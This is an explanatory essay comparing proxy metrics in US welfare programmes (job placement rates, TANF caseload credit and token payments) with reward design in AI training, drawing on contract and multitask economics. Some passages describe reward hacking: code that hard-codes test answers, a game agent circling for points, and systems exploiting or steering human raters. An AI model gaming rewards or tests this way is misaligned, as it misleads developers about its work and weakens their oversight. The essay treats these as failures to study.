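# Proxy metrics that reward task completion and miss downstream outcomes

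## Tasks, outcomes and impacts in welfare programmes and AI systems

A proxy metric is a quantity that people measure in place of the result they want. A welfare agency that wants poor families to be better off may count the adults it places in jobs. A company that wants useful software from an AI system may count the programming tasks for which the system's code passes the tests. Such counts are quick and inexpensive to collect, and they often move with the result that matters, but they can also rise while family income, health, learning or software quality stays flat or gets worse.

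### From activity to downstream outcome

Suppose a mother of two, out of work for a year, goes to an American job centre. An adviser interviews her, helps with her CV and enrols her on a six-week course in stock control. These are the centre's activities. Its outputs are the things it can count as soon as the course ends: a finished course, a closed case and, if a warehouse hires her, a placement. The downstream outcomes are what happens to her afterwards, including whether she still has work a year later, whether her wages cover the benefits she loses and the childcare she now pays for, and how her children do at school.

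Suppose a programmer asks an AI coding assistant to repair a function that miscalculates delivery charges. The activity is reading the files, rewriting the function and running the tests. The output is a change that passes the tests and that the programmer accepts. The downstream outcome is whether customers pay the right charge over the following months, and whether the next programmer can understand the code well enough to alter it. If the tests cover only domestic orders, the repaired function can pass them all and still overcharge every customer abroad.

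Job placement has features of both an output and an outcome, because it changes the client's situation but the centre can record it the same day. The distinction depends on how much of the intended result is still to come when the score is recorded. *U.S. Employment and Training Programs and Performance Standards System Design* (Courty, Heinrich and colleagues, 2011) recounts how the US Department of Labor twice moved the measurement later. Under the Job Training Partnership Act of 1982 (JTPA), officials first checked whether participants had jobs when they left the programme, and later whether they had jobs three months after leaving. The Workforce Investment Act (WIA), which replaced JTPA in July 2000, extended the follow-up to six months. A client who loses her job in the fifth month and finds no other would count as a success under both JTPA rules but as a failure on WIA's retention measure,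 which is the share of people employed in the first quarter after leaving who are also employed in the third.

### Impact and the comparison group

Impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the programme or system. Without help, the mother of two might still have found warehouse work in the spring, and the programmer might have fixed the function in an afternoon. If so, the output and the downstream outcome can both be excellent while the impact is close to zero.

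Write Y₁ for a person's result with the programme and Y₀ for the same person's result without it. The impact on that person is Y₁ − Y₀, and nobody can ever observe both halves. An evaluator therefore needs other people to stand in for the missing Y₀, and the choice of those people decides whether the answer means anything. Comparing participants with non-participants yields a sum of two things:

average Y₁ of participants − average Y₀ of non-participants = average impact on participants + (average Y₀ of participants − average Y₀ of non-participants)

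The term in brackets is selection bias, the difference in outcomes between participants and non-participants that would have existed without the programme. If more motivated people sign up, the bias is positive and makes the programme look more effective than it is. If the programme takes people in deeper trouble, the bias is negative and hides real benefits.

Random assignment makes the expected value of the bracketed term zero. The evaluator uses a lottery to choose which eligible people get the programme, so the groups do not differ systematically in age, schooling, motivation or any other trait, recorded or not. With enough people, the remaining gap between the groups is the impact, within a margin of error that the evaluator can calculate. The same design works for the coding assistant, with a lottery used to choose the tasks on which programmers may use it.

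In a hypothetical example, Centre A places 80 of its 100 clients in work, but 76 of those 80 would have found jobs unaided. Centre B places 40 of 100, of whom 25 would have found jobs unaided. Centre A makes twice as many placements, but Centre B has more impact because it puts 15 extra people in work, compared with Centre A's 4.

Comparing the same people before and after a programme is a common but weak substitute. The WIA measures that Courty and colleagues list include the average change in adults' earnings from before the programme to after it. People tend to enrol when they have just lost a job or had a bad year, so their earnings would often have recovered without the programme. The measure also excludes adults who had no job in the first quarter after leaving, who are the people the programme helped least.

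Random assignment also has problems, mainly that people drop out. The New Jersey negative income tax experiment, which offered poor families a guaranteed income for three years, lost 25.3% of its control group over that time but only 6.5% of the group offered the most generous terms. A difference that large can make a programme appear to have an effect when it has none. Even so, random assignment lets evaluators detect this bias and put rough bounds on it, which is much harder with groups that formed on their own.

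### Why agencies and developers use proxies anyway

Outcomes appear late, so a director who must decide in March whether to keep a course running cannot wait to see what the trainees earn two years later.

Downstream outcomes also cost money to measure. To learn whether a former trainee had a job six months after leaving, states needed wage records from the unemployment insurance system. Courty and colleagues report that some states struggled to get access to those records or to build the data systems for using them. Jobs in other states were also difficult to track, so the Department of Labor promoted an exchange of wage data between states, which every state had joined by August 2009.

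Outcomes also depend on events outside a centre's control, such as a factory closing, a child falling ill or a rival firm starting to hire. A centre can do good work in a town that is losing jobs and still have poor results a year later. A measurement taken close to the centre's own work is less affected by such events, which is an argument for the proxy on grounds of fairness as well as cost.

AI developers face a version of the same problem. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) point out that success in many applications is hard to define formally and hard to measure, and that a signal that arrives only rarely may be poorly suited to learning. Designers often respond with "reward shaping", which means transforming the signal, for instance by adding credit for intermediate steps, to give the system more to learn from. Kaufmann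 and colleagues warn that shaping makes a system more likely to earn credit for behaviour that usually accompanies success but has no value in itself.

### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become less useful as a measure once it becomes a target. It began as a remark about British monetary policy. Around 1970, economists at the Bank of England estimated how much money people would hold at given levels of income and interest rates, and found the relationship quite stable. That finding was one argument for the Bank's decision in 1971 to drop direct limits on bank lending and rely on interest rates to control the money supply. Within a couple of years, the relationship no longer held for the broad measure of money. Without the limits, banks competed for deposits by offering much better rates, and some borrowers could profit by depositing the money they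 borrowed. Broad money grew rapidly for reasons that had little to do with incomes. The relationship still held for a narrower measure, which the Bank had not chosen as its main guide.

Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank, noticed that much the same had happened in other countries, nearly always to whichever measure the central bank preferred. He made the point, partly as a joke, in a footnote to *Problems of monetary management* (1975). He wrote that a regularity found in past data "will tend to collapse" when somebody starts to use it for control (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*).

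The better-known version comes from *'Improving ratings'*, a paper on the auditing of British universities, in which Strathern (1997) wrote that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". She took the idea from Keith Hoskin, a writer on accounting. Her version is catchier than Goodhart's sentence but less accurate, because it leaves out "tend". *Goodhart's Law*, a glossary entry for researchers by Parker, Parsons and Azevedo, is looser still and defines the law as the observation that measuring something inherently changes behaviour. Goodhart's regularity had survived being measured. It failed when the Bank began to use it to guide policy and changed the rules for the banks at the same time.

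Manheim and Garrabrant's account is the most useful of these for judging a particular score. They start with a metric that can improve a system, and say the trouble begins when people push it so far that further optimisation does nothing or does harm. On this view a target can be useful for years before it stops being so, and the amount of pressure matters. In the WIA system the pressure was financial. For a time, states that met their targets could apply for grants of between $750,000 and $3 million, and states that missed them two years running risked losing 5% of their funding.

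### Welfare-to-work programmes

Welfare-to-work programmes require or help people on benefits to look for work, train or take a job. A mandate makes the benefit conditional on taking part. A sanction cuts or stops payments to people who do not comply, and a time limit ends payments after a set number of months, even for people who have complied. Work-first programmes try to get people into almost any job quickly, on the theory that people advance by working. Others start with education or training and accept a delay in the hope of better pay. In the United States, Aid to Families with Dependent Children (AFDC) was the main cash benefit for poor families until 1996, and the federal government paid a share of whatever each state spent on families who qualified. Congress then replaced it with Temporary Assistance for Needy Families (TANF), which gave each state a fixed block grant. TANF limited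 federally funded cash aid to sixty months for most families with an adult recipient. It also required each state to reach a set work participation rate, which is the share of counted families in which someone does enough hours of listed activities. States whose caseloads had fallen received a credit towards that rate. The job training centres under JTPA and WIA served some of the same people, but participation was voluntary.

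### AI training and evaluation

In reinforcement learning, a system improves by trial and error. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick its next action, such as the next piece of text for a language model. After acting, the system receives a numerical reward, and training adjusts the policy to make highly rewarded actions more likely. Traditionally, a designer writes the reward function by hand. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) bases the reward on people's judgements instead. In a common form, people compare pairs of outputs and mark the one they prefer, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict those preferences, and the first system then trains to score well with the reward model. This process uses approval as a proxy for usefulness, and the reward model's prediction as a proxy for approval. For tasks with a checkable answer, developers can use a verifiable reward,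 computed by an automatic check such as a unit test. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare finished systems.

Kaufmann and colleagues think human feedback is often closer to the true objective than a hand-written reward, which seems right for anything as hard to specify as a helpful answer. They also report disagreement about how much it helps. A system may learn to steer its human teachers towards feedback that is easier to satisfy, or to exploit mistakes in their judgement. Either would be reward hacking, which means scoring well on the specified reward in a way that fails its purpose.

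### Three ways a proxy can fail

People often cite Goodhart's law for any disappointing metric. That runs together three failures with different causes and different remedies.

A proxy can omit an outcome. The mother of two takes the warehouse job, and her family ends up with less money than before because her lost benefits and childcare costs exceed her wages. Nobody has cheated, and the centre may well have caused the placement, but the placement rate doesn't measure family income. The delivery-charge repair that fails on foreign orders is the same kind of case. The obvious remedy is to measure the missing outcome, though its weight in the score also matters. In a WIA example from Courty and colleagues, a state places 75% of adults against a target of 70%, for a score of 107, while 60% keep a job against a target of 62%, for a score of 96.8. The surplus on placements offsets the shortfall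 on retention, so the state passes on these two measures together.

A proxy can also count results that would have happened anyway, as with most of Centre A's placements. Even if a centre tracked its clients' earnings for ten years, it would not know how much it had added to them, because that requires information about people who went without the programme. JTPA's administrators partly addressed this problem with a regression model, which most states adopted, to set each centre's expected performance. Such adjustments are meant to allow for differences in clients and local economies. They make comparisons between centres fairer, but they cannot show how the same clients would have done without any centre.

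The third failure is gaming, in which someone raises the score without improving the result it is meant to measure. In a school experiment in Texarkana, in the United States, around 1970, private contractors were to be paid according to their pupils' gains on an achievement test, and they taught the children the answers to specific items on it. An AI system can do the equivalent by writing code that recognises the test inputs and prints the expected answers. This can happen without any intention to deceive, because training strengthens whatever scored well. A comparison group offers little protection. If a lottery had chosen the Texarkana pupils, the experiment would have correctly found a large impact on test scores, but the finding would have been worthless. An outside evaluator discovered the gaming in Texarkana. Detecting it requires a measurement that the people or system under pressure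 cannot influence, such as a different test or an outside inspection.

Some practices fall under two of these headings. Creaming, or favouring clients who are easy to place, is a way of gaming the placement rate. It works because the rate counts people who would have found work anyway, and subtracting them from the score would remove most of the incentive. Local administrators had the opportunity to cream under JTPA because the programme had funding to serve less than 3% of eligible people and gave administrators considerable freedom over whom to take.

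## Why rewarding one measured result draws effort from the others

Creaming affects which clients a job centre takes. A score can also change what staff do for the clients they have, because a caseworker who spends an hour arranging a placement can't spend it on anything else.

### A caseworker with ten hours

Suppose a caseworker has 10 hours a week for a group of clients. She spends *a* hours on placement (finding vacancies and arranging interviews) and *b* hours on stability (sorting out the childcare, transport and disputes at work that determine whether clients keep their jobs). The value of her work is 2√a + 2√b. The square roots give both tasks diminishing returns, so the first hour on either does more good than the tenth. Her agency counts only placements, so her score is 2√a.

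| Hours on placement | Hours on stability | Score | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2.83 | 8.49 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 | 8.94 |
| 6 | 4 | 4.90 | 8.90 |
| 8 | 2 | 5.66 | 8.49 |
| 9 | 1 | 6.00 | 8.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 6.32 | 6.32 |

An even split produces the most value. If she instead maximizes the score, the score rises by 41% and value falls by 29%.

The harm depends on how many hours she already spends on placement. If she had been spending only two, rewarding placements would at first raise both the score and the value. Going from five hours to six raises the score by almost 10% and lowers the value by about half of one percent. The tenth hour adds 0.32 to the score and takes 1.68 from the value. An agency that watched only the score would see improvement throughout. The numbers are invented, and the steep drop at the end comes from the square roots, but any pair of tasks with diminishing returns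 and a fixed total of hours will produce a similar rise and fall.

### The multitask model

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) gave the standard economic treatment of this problem in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. They wanted to explain why so many employers pay fixed wages even when they have good measures of output and workers respond strongly to bonuses. Earlier models, in which a worker had a single task, predicted much more incentive pay than firms use.

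Economists call the person who wants the work done the principal and the person who does it the agent. In the simplest version of the problem, the agent has two tasks. The main example is a teacher who can work on basic skills, which a test measures, or on higher-order thinking, which the test doesn't measure.

1. The agent chooses an effort t₁ on the measured task and t₂ on the unmeasured one. These efforts cost the agent C(t₁, t₂) in time and fatigue, and they bring the principal a benefit B(t₁, t₂).
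2. The principal observes a score x, equal to t₁ plus random noise with variance σ², and pays a wage of αx + β. Here α is the bonus per point and β is a fixed salary.
3. The agent works on the measured task until one more unit of effort costs as much as the bonus it earns. On the unmeasured task, extra effort earns nothing, so the agent stops where one more unit would begin to be a burden.
4. The principal foresees this and picks the α that makes the total surplus as large as possible. The surplus is the benefit, minus the agent's cost, minus an allowance for the risk that a noisy score puts on the agent's pay.

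The effect of a larger bonus on the unmeasured task depends on C₁₂, which is how much harder effort on one task makes a little more effort on the other. If C₁₂ is positive, the tasks are substitutes. For example, a teacher who has spent the afternoon on test practice has less energy for discussion. A larger bonus raises effort on the measured task, t₁, which makes the last unit of effort on the unmeasured task, t₂, a burden, so the teacher cuts back on t₂. Each extra unit of t₁ reduces t₂ by C₁₂/C₂₂ units, where C₂₂ is the rate at which the unmeasured task gets harder as the teacher does more of it.

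The best bonus, when the teacher does some of both tasks, is

α = (B₁ − B₂ · C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are the benefits of one more unit of effort on each task, C₁₁ is the counterpart of C₂₂ for the measured task, and r is the agent's dislike of risk. The numerator is the gain from extra measured work minus the value of the unmeasured work it displaces. Suppose one more unit of test preparation is worth 1 and displaces half a unit of other teaching worth 1.5 per unit. The numerator is then 0.25 instead of 1. The denominator reduces the bonus further if the score is noisy and the agent dislikes risk.

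A perfectly accurate test would set σ² to zero, which would remove the correction in the denominator but leave the numerator unchanged. Measuring the same task more accurately therefore doesn't solve the problem. If the displaced work is valuable enough, the numerator is negative, and the principal would do best to penalise the measured result.

### Why weak incentives can be best

The case for weak incentives is clearest when the agent cares only about total effort, not how it is divided between tasks. Such an agent puts all its effort into whichever task pays more per unit of effort, so the principal must pay the same rate for both tasks to get both done. Since the principal can't pay a bonus for the unmeasured task, the bonus for the measured one must also be zero.

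Holmstrom and Milgrom apply this to home renovation. Bonuses for finishing on time are uncommon, even though they would be easy to write into the contract and builders often finish late, at great inconvenience to the owner. In their model, the owner also wants care and attention to detail, which nobody can measure and without which the job is worthless. Any bonus for punctuality, however small, leads the builder to put all their effort into finishing on time. With a fixed fee, the builder has no reason to favour either task and is willing to divide the time as the owner asks. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the fixed fee is best even when the builder doesn't mind risk.

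The proof assumes that people do some work without a bonus, because they find it tolerable or even pleasant up to a point. A fixed fee would buy nothing from a builder who worked only for a bonus. So the argument for weak incentives is stronger for teachers and caseworkers who would do a decent job on a salary than for people who would not.

The theory fits some facts about pay. McDonald's and Burger King franchisees kept at least 90% of their sales revenue after royalties, while managers of similar company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentive pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that franchisees can have strong incentives because they also own the restaurant's long-term value and would lose by running it down. This evidence is suggestive, since other explanations could account for the same patterns. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention one for the renovation case, which is that owners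 change the design so often that a deadline clause would soon be void.

### Distortion and the angle between score and value

Holmstrom and Milgrom show why a partial measure can be harmful, but an agency with several imperfect measures also needs a way to compare them. *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) characterises a performance measure by its distortion and its risk. *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)* (Gibbons, 2001) works through a version with two tasks. Leaving out random noise, the value of the work is V = f₁t₁ + f₂t₂ and the measure is P = g₁t₁ + g₂t₂, where t₁ and t₂ are the effort put into each task. Per unit of effort, f₁ and f₂ are the value added and g₁ and g₂ are the change in the score. The pairs (f₁, f₂) and (g₁, g₂) can be drawn as two arrows from the same point, f and g, with θ the angle between them.

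If the agent's cost is ½t₁² + ½t₂² and each point earns a bonus α, the agent chooses t₁ = αg₁ and t₂ = αg₂. The mix of work therefore follows g, whatever the size of the bonus. Raising the bonus gets more work of the same mix. For an agent who is indifferent to risk, the best bonus is

α = (|f| / |g|) · cos θ

where |f| and |g| are the lengths of the arrows. The ratio of the lengths corrects for scores that are easy to push up. The cosine is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, where the best bonus is nothing at all.

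The angle θ also determines how much surplus is lost when the measure is distorted. *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks* (Budde, 2006) shows that, under the same assumptions, the best available contract preserves a share cos² θ of the surplus that a perfect measure would allow. If two tasks matter equally and the score counts only one, then f = (1, 1), g = (1, 0) and θ is 45 degrees, so half the surplus is lost.

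The ten-hour caseworker example is the same 45-degree case if √a and √b stand for her efforts. She keeps cos 45°, or 71%, of the value, which matches the 29% loss in the table. She loses less than half because her hours are fixed, so the time she takes from stability goes into placement. In the model Gibbons works through, the tasks don't compete for time, and the agent leaves the unrewarded one undone.

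In Baker's framework, a good measure is also one that, when rewarded, leads people to do things that raise the desired result. People often make the mistake of choosing the score that has moved most closely with that result in past data, which doesn't show this. Gibbons gives the example of a division's accounting earnings and the firm's share price. The two may be highly correlated because both rise and fall with the business cycle, but a manager paid on earnings has a reason to neglect long-term investments that the share price reflects. Similarly, placements and family incomes could be correlated because both rise when local employers are hiring, even if paying for placements doesn't lead caseworkers to do things that raise incomes.

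Sears, the American retailer, paid its car mechanics according to the profits from repairs that customers authorised. Mechanics misled customers into paying for unnecessary work, California officials prepared to close the company's repair business in the state, and Sears abolished the scheme in 1992. By contrast, Gibbons reports a study by Edward Lazear of a company that fits car windscreens, where output rose after the company switched from salaries to payment per windscreen. The job was narrow and easy to monitor, so the number of windscreens fitted captured most of what the company wanted. Gibbons treats this company as an exception, and few jobs in a welfare agency are as easy to specify as fitting a windscreen.

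### Proxies that omit part of what people value

Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that the principal knows which tasks matter and picks the bonus accordingly. The designer of an AI system, however, may choose a reward that omits some of what matters and then let the system pursue it without limit. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents a mathematical model of this situation. A person wants more of each of L attributes of the world, but limited resources prevent them all from rising together. The person gives a machine a proxy that depends on fewer than L of the attributes, and the machine keeps changing the world to raise the proxy as far as possible.

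Their first theorem is that if this process settles down, every attribute the proxy omits ends at its lowest possible level. Otherwise, the machine could still raise its proxy score by lowering an omitted attribute a little and putting the freed resources into one the proxy counts, so the process would not have settled.

That outcome need not be a disaster, because the lowest possible level may be tolerable. The main theorem gives conditions under which the person's utility eventually falls below any level one cares to name:

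- For every level of utility, the states of the world that are both feasible and at least that good form a closed and bounded set (mathematicians call such a set compact). Loosely, if the machine pushes the world far enough in any direction, the result is either impossible or bad. One way to satisfy this condition is to have returns to every attribute that shrink towards zero, along with some technical restrictions.
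- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. The lower the level of utility in question, the further it has to be able to fall.
- The proxy stays fixed, and the machine optimises it completely.

Under these conditions, the result holds whichever attributes the designer included and whichever algorithm the machine uses. The compactness condition is also necessary for a guarantee this general. Where it fails, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell can construct a proxy, and a way of optimising it, that never drives utility permanently below a certain level.

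They illustrate the model with a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four quantities can add up to at most 100, which represents limited user attention and screen space. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement quality. As the system optimises the proxy, utility rises, levels off and then falls quickly.

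The size of the loss depends heavily on the second condition. The best state has 5 of each attribute, for a total of 20. If no attribute can go below zero, the state with the highest proxy score has about 7.07 of each counted attribute and none of the others, for a total of 14.1. This 29% loss is the same as the caseworker's because the proxy again counts half of several equally important things. Her loss stops there because she can't spend less than zero hours on stability. It could be unlimited only if she could do active harm, perhaps by moving clients out of secure jobs so that she could place them again. "Arbitrarily bad" is therefore a reasonable description of what can happen when a system has a great deal of freedom to act, but it exaggerates the risk in most offices.

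### Reward functions as incomplete contracts

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) argue in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* that designers usually can't write a complete proxy, for reasons that lawyers and economists know from contracts. A complete contract would set the agent's reward for every action in every circumstance. Even an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 is incomplete, since the parties presumably don't intend delivery if a hurricane destroys the crop, or payment if the peas are rotten.

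The reasons contracts have gaps apply quite well to AI reward functions. People drafting contracts fail to foresee some circumstances, much as AI designers fail to foresee some side effects, and both kinds of work take effort. Contracts also omit things that a court could not verify, just as reward functions omit things that nobody yet knows how to make a system learn. In both cases, people may also leave a gap on purpose, planning to fill it once they know more. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". Their example of an unforeseen circumstance is a boat-racing video game in which OpenAI rewarded a system for points. The system learned to score highly by circling around the targets without ever finishing the race.

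The multitask model also applies to self-driving cars. A self-driving car should reach its destination quickly and make room for other drivers. Speed is easy to reward, but consideration for others is hard to reward reliably. The designer may therefore need to weaken the reward for speed or, in some cases, leave an easily measured result out of the reward.

Incomplete contracts can work among people because law and custom supply terms that the contract leaves out, but machines largely lack this help. Suppose a contract pays a worker for each box she carries across a room, and one day there is a vase in her path. The contract doesn't mention vases, but she walks around it because she might have to pay for the damage or lose her job, and she would feel bad about breaking it. A robot with the same contract as its reward function will ignore the vase. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think that any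 robust solution will need AI systems that can consult norms outside the contract, as the worker does.

The analogy is limited because a worker has her own aims, which the employer has to pay her to put aside, whereas a designer chooses what an AI system will pursue. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield reply that a conflict appears anyway once the stated reward differs from what people want. But the difference affects the remedy. A flat wage works for the builder because he is willing to do some careful work regardless, while a learning system would learn nothing from a flat reward because every action scores the same. The closest equivalent to the builder's willingness in a language model is probably what it learned from human writing before any training on rewards, which may include that people don't want their vases broken. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends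 the contract analogy to these models and points out that a complete contract would need the right reward for every pairing of an input with a possible output, and there are far too many to specify.

### When the effect is weak and when it is strong

All of this assumes that the measured and unmeasured tasks compete. Sometimes effort on one task makes the other easier, and C₁₂ is then negative. A caseworker who visits employers to find vacancies may learn which of them treat their staff well, which helps her place clients in jobs they will keep. The second part of the numerator in Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula then raises the best bonus above what it would be for unrelated tasks.

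Budde gives an example in which the principal cares about one task but the score counts two equally. The best contract preserves half of the possible surplus if the tasks are independent, and three quarters if each makes the other easier. His formula gives the same figures when both tasks matter but the score counts only one. A cautious principal shouldn't rely heavily on these results, because Bond and Gomes (2009), in *Multitask principal-agent problems*, allow tasks to be either complements or substitutes and find that the best incentive schemes are generally "fragile", meaning sensitive to small changes.

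The effect is also weaker if the agent cares about the result. Suppose the ten-hour caseworker gives equal weight to her score and to the true value of her work. She then spends eight hours on placement and two on stability, and the loss of value is 5% instead of 29%. Some concern for clients prevents most of the loss because most of it comes from taking the last few hours away from stability. In the model in *Misaligned Agents* (Chaigneau, 2026), firms do best to hire managers whose own preferences lean towards whatever the firm measures badly. The firm can then attach strong incentives to the results it measures well and rely on the managers not to neglect the rest. By the same logic, a welfare agency that pays for placements needs caseworkers who also care about stability.

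Mild optimisation also helps. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, within some region around the starting point, every improvement in the proxy is a real improvement if the proxy contains the attributes that matter most at the margin and the machine sacrifices other things only when the counted attributes benefit. A person who revises the proxy before the machine leaves that region can keep making gains, provided the machine changes the world slowly enough for the person to keep up and does not interfere with the revisions. If the machine can waste resources freely, the guarantee no longer holds, and the safest policy in the worst case is to switch the machine off immediately.

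Much of the distortion in real agencies may be mild. *The Performance of Performance Standards* (Heckman, Heinrich and colleagues, 2011), a volume on American job training, describes Pascal Courty and Gerald Marschke's classification of responses to a target. Some are accounting tricks that have no effect on the organisation's work, some raise the score while doing harm, and others are misallocations that do some good, but less than the same resources could have done elsewhere. A caseworker who spends six hours on placement instead of five is an example of misallocation, and an agency might reasonably accept the small loss it causes in return for more effort overall.

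A small error in the proxy can still cause a large loss. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) examines rewards that give a little credit for an instrumental goal, one worth reaching only because it leads to the real goal. In its central example, the real goal earns a large reward M, but a system that pursues it must then spend a very long time in a low-reward state. The proxy also gives M/20 for each step at the instrumental goal, where the system can stay indefinitely. If a full round trip to the real goal takes 1,000 steps, pursuing it earns an average of M/1,000 per step, so the system earns fifty times as much proxy reward by staying at the instrumental goal.

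A placement is an instrumental goal in this sense, since most of its value lies in the lasting job that may follow. Suppose a centre earns 20 points for each lasting job and 1 point for each placement. If a lasting job takes 40 weeks of a caseworker's time and she can arrange a placement every week, she earns the centre twice as many points by moving clients from one short job to the next.

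## Caseload as a score in US welfare policy

Under TANF, a state can earn most or all of its score from families who leave the benefit rolls, whether or not anyone in them has found work.

### The work standard as an algorithm

The federal government judges states mainly on their work participation rate. The Congressional Research Service's *Work Requirements* (2026), written for members of Congress, explains how the rule operates. It binds the state, which then decides what to ask of individual recipients. For each fiscal year, which runs from October to September, the calculation goes as follows:

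1. Compare the number of families on cash aid in the previous year with the number in a base year that Congress has chosen. Each percentage point of decline earns one point of caseload reduction credit.
2. Remove any part of the decline that came from changes in the eligibility rules, and add credit for state spending above a legal minimum.
3. Set the effective standard at max(0, 50 − credit).
4. Calculate the work participation rate, the share of counted families with enough hours of listed activities.
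5. The state passes if its rate is at least as high as its effective standard.

To count toward a state's work participation rate, a family usually needs 30 hours of work activities a week, or 20 for a single parent with a child under six. The required rate starts at 50% for all families, with a separate standard that starts at 90% for two-parent families. A state that misses either standard risks losing up to 5% of its block grant, and the penalty can rise to 21% if it keeps failing.

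Three states in fiscal year 2023 show how differently the rule can work:

| State | Credit | Effective standard | Work participation rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | 50.0 | 0.0% | 2.6% | Met |
| California | 38.6 | 11.4% | 46.7% | Met |
| Idaho | 0.0 | 50.0% | 67.0% | Met |

Every state met the standard for all families that year. Florida would have met it even if nobody on its rolls had worked at all. Idaho had to get half of its counted families into work activities, and it exceeded that share.

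*TANF 101* (Lower-Basch and Burnside 2023, updated August 2026) lists Oregon as the only state that failed its participation standard in 2024, with a rate of 46.1% and no credit, while South Carolina passed with 5.2%. Florida's credit fell to 41.0 percentage points that year, which raised its standard to 9.0%, and its rate rose from 2.6% to 9.9%. That increase is what we would expect if states report about as much participation as they need, though one state's change over one year proves little.

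A state can have a low participation rate even when its recipients are active. States must document every hour they claim, and some choose to leave hours unreported. Texas reports only hours in regular jobs, which it can check against administrative data. States also get no partial credit, so a parent who attends for three weeks and misses most of the fourth because of a sick child counts as a non-participant for the month. Treatment for addiction or mental illness counts only as part of job search, which is limited to a few weeks a year.

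Lower-Basch and Burnside cite a 2008 study of employment counsellors in Minnesota, who spent 53% of their TANF time on documentation and 47% on direct services such as helping with job searches. They write for CLASP, which opposes TANF's work requirements, but the administrative burden they describe is easy to believe. Like the caseworker with ten hours, these counsellors spent time on the score that they could have spent on clients.

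### Why a closed case can count twice

Congress had a sensible reason for the caseload reduction credit. A mother who works while receiving a small benefit raises her state's work participation rate. If she then earns enough to leave welfare, the rate falls, so without some correction her success would count against the state.

Suppose a state had 10,000 families on aid in the base year and now has 8,000, all of which count under the rule. In 2,000 of these families, someone completes enough hours to meet the requirement. The table shows where the state stands at the start and after each of three possible changes.

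| Change | Families on aid | Families with enough hours | Rate | Standard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8,000 | 2,000 | 25.0% | 30% | Missed |
| 400 more families take part | 8,000 | 2,400 | 30.0% | 30% | Met |
| 400 working families earn their way off aid | 7,600 | 1,600 | 21.1% | 26% | Missed |
| 400 non-participating families lose aid | 7,600 | 2,000 | 26.3% | 26% | Met |

When working families leave, the credit does what Congress wanted. The rate drops by about four points, the standard drops by four, and the state is no worse off. But removing 400 families who weren't taking part gets the state over the line just as surely as engaging 400 more. Each of those closed cases lowers the standard and also shrinks the denominator of the rate. (The lower standard arrives a year later, because the credit uses the previous year's caseload.)

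Reducing the caseload also costs a state less than adding 400 new participants, who need staff, supervision and often childcare. The federal grant is fixed, so a state that pays fewer benefits can spend the savings on other TANF purposes.

The second step of the algorithm is supposed to guard against this. A state that lowers its income limit gets no credit for the families this excludes. But federal officials acknowledge that a state keeps its full credit if it enforces an existing sanction more aggressively. Lower-Basch and Burnside report that after Congress tightened the standard in 2006, most states changed their policies so that they quickly impose full-family sanctions, which stop the whole family's benefit, including the children's share.

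In its report on the credit, a House committee wrote that states could move away from participation rates, which it called largely a "process" measurement, to "a true outcome", namely a reduction in welfare dependency. The committee had a point about participation, since hours of attendance are an output and don't show whether anyone became more employable. The caseload measures dependency exactly if dependency means receiving the benefit. But if it means being unable to support a family without the benefit, the caseload is a poor proxy, because it ends up one case lower whether a mother gets a job, a caseworker closes her case over a missed appointment, or a newly poor family never applies.

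### Earnings rules and ten-dollar payments

The standard also encouraged states to let recipients keep more of their benefit while working, because a recipient with an ordinary job counts towards the rate. Under AFDC, federal rules had cut benefits so quickly as earnings rose that many recipients who found a job soon lost eligibility, and in 1995 only 9% of adult recipients were employed. TANF let states set their own rules, and most became more generous to recipients who worked. This probably helped families, since trials before 1996 had found that such rules could raise both employment and income. From 2000 to 2013, about 20% to 25% of adult recipients were employed.

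After 2005, some states adopted a less useful way to raise their work participation rates, which was to send very small payments to families in which a parent already had a job. These families often had no other connection to the cash programme. The payment is legally "assistance", so the family counts as a success without anyone having to find work. Some states paid as little as $1 a month on top of food benefits. California paid $10 a month to working families who received food benefits, and in fiscal year 2015 its programme helped raise the national share of adult recipients with jobs to 38%.

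The payments also add families to the state's caseload, which reduces its credit. If the state with 8,000 families sent $10 a month to 1,000 working families, its rate would rise from 25% to 33.3%, but the next year its standard would rise from 30% to 40%. The method therefore suits states with little or no credit to lose. In a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2026), the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which oversees TANF, estimates that about five states use the method now and about a dozen have used it at some point.

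These payments make national figures on work under TANF hard to interpret. Lower-Basch and Burnside give an official participation rate of 35.4% for 2024. *TANF and Work* (2026), a June brief from the Administration for Children and Families, the part of HHS that runs the programme, puts the share of all TANF families with someone working enough hours at 8%, or 19% in a broader population that includes what it calls "token payment" cases. The 8% figure is lower than the official rate partly because it counts all TANF families, while the official rate generally excludes the many families in which only the children receive aid. In 2023, the official rate covered 617,000 of about one million families.

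### Two-parent families and extra spending

The 90% work standard for two-parent families is so high that many states avoid it. Until 2006, a state could support these families in a separate programme, paid for with state money that still counted towards its TANF spending requirement. Congress then included families in those programmes when calculating whether a state met the standard. Some states responded by paying for two-parent families with money that they don't report under TANF, which removes the families from both the federal figures and the work standard.

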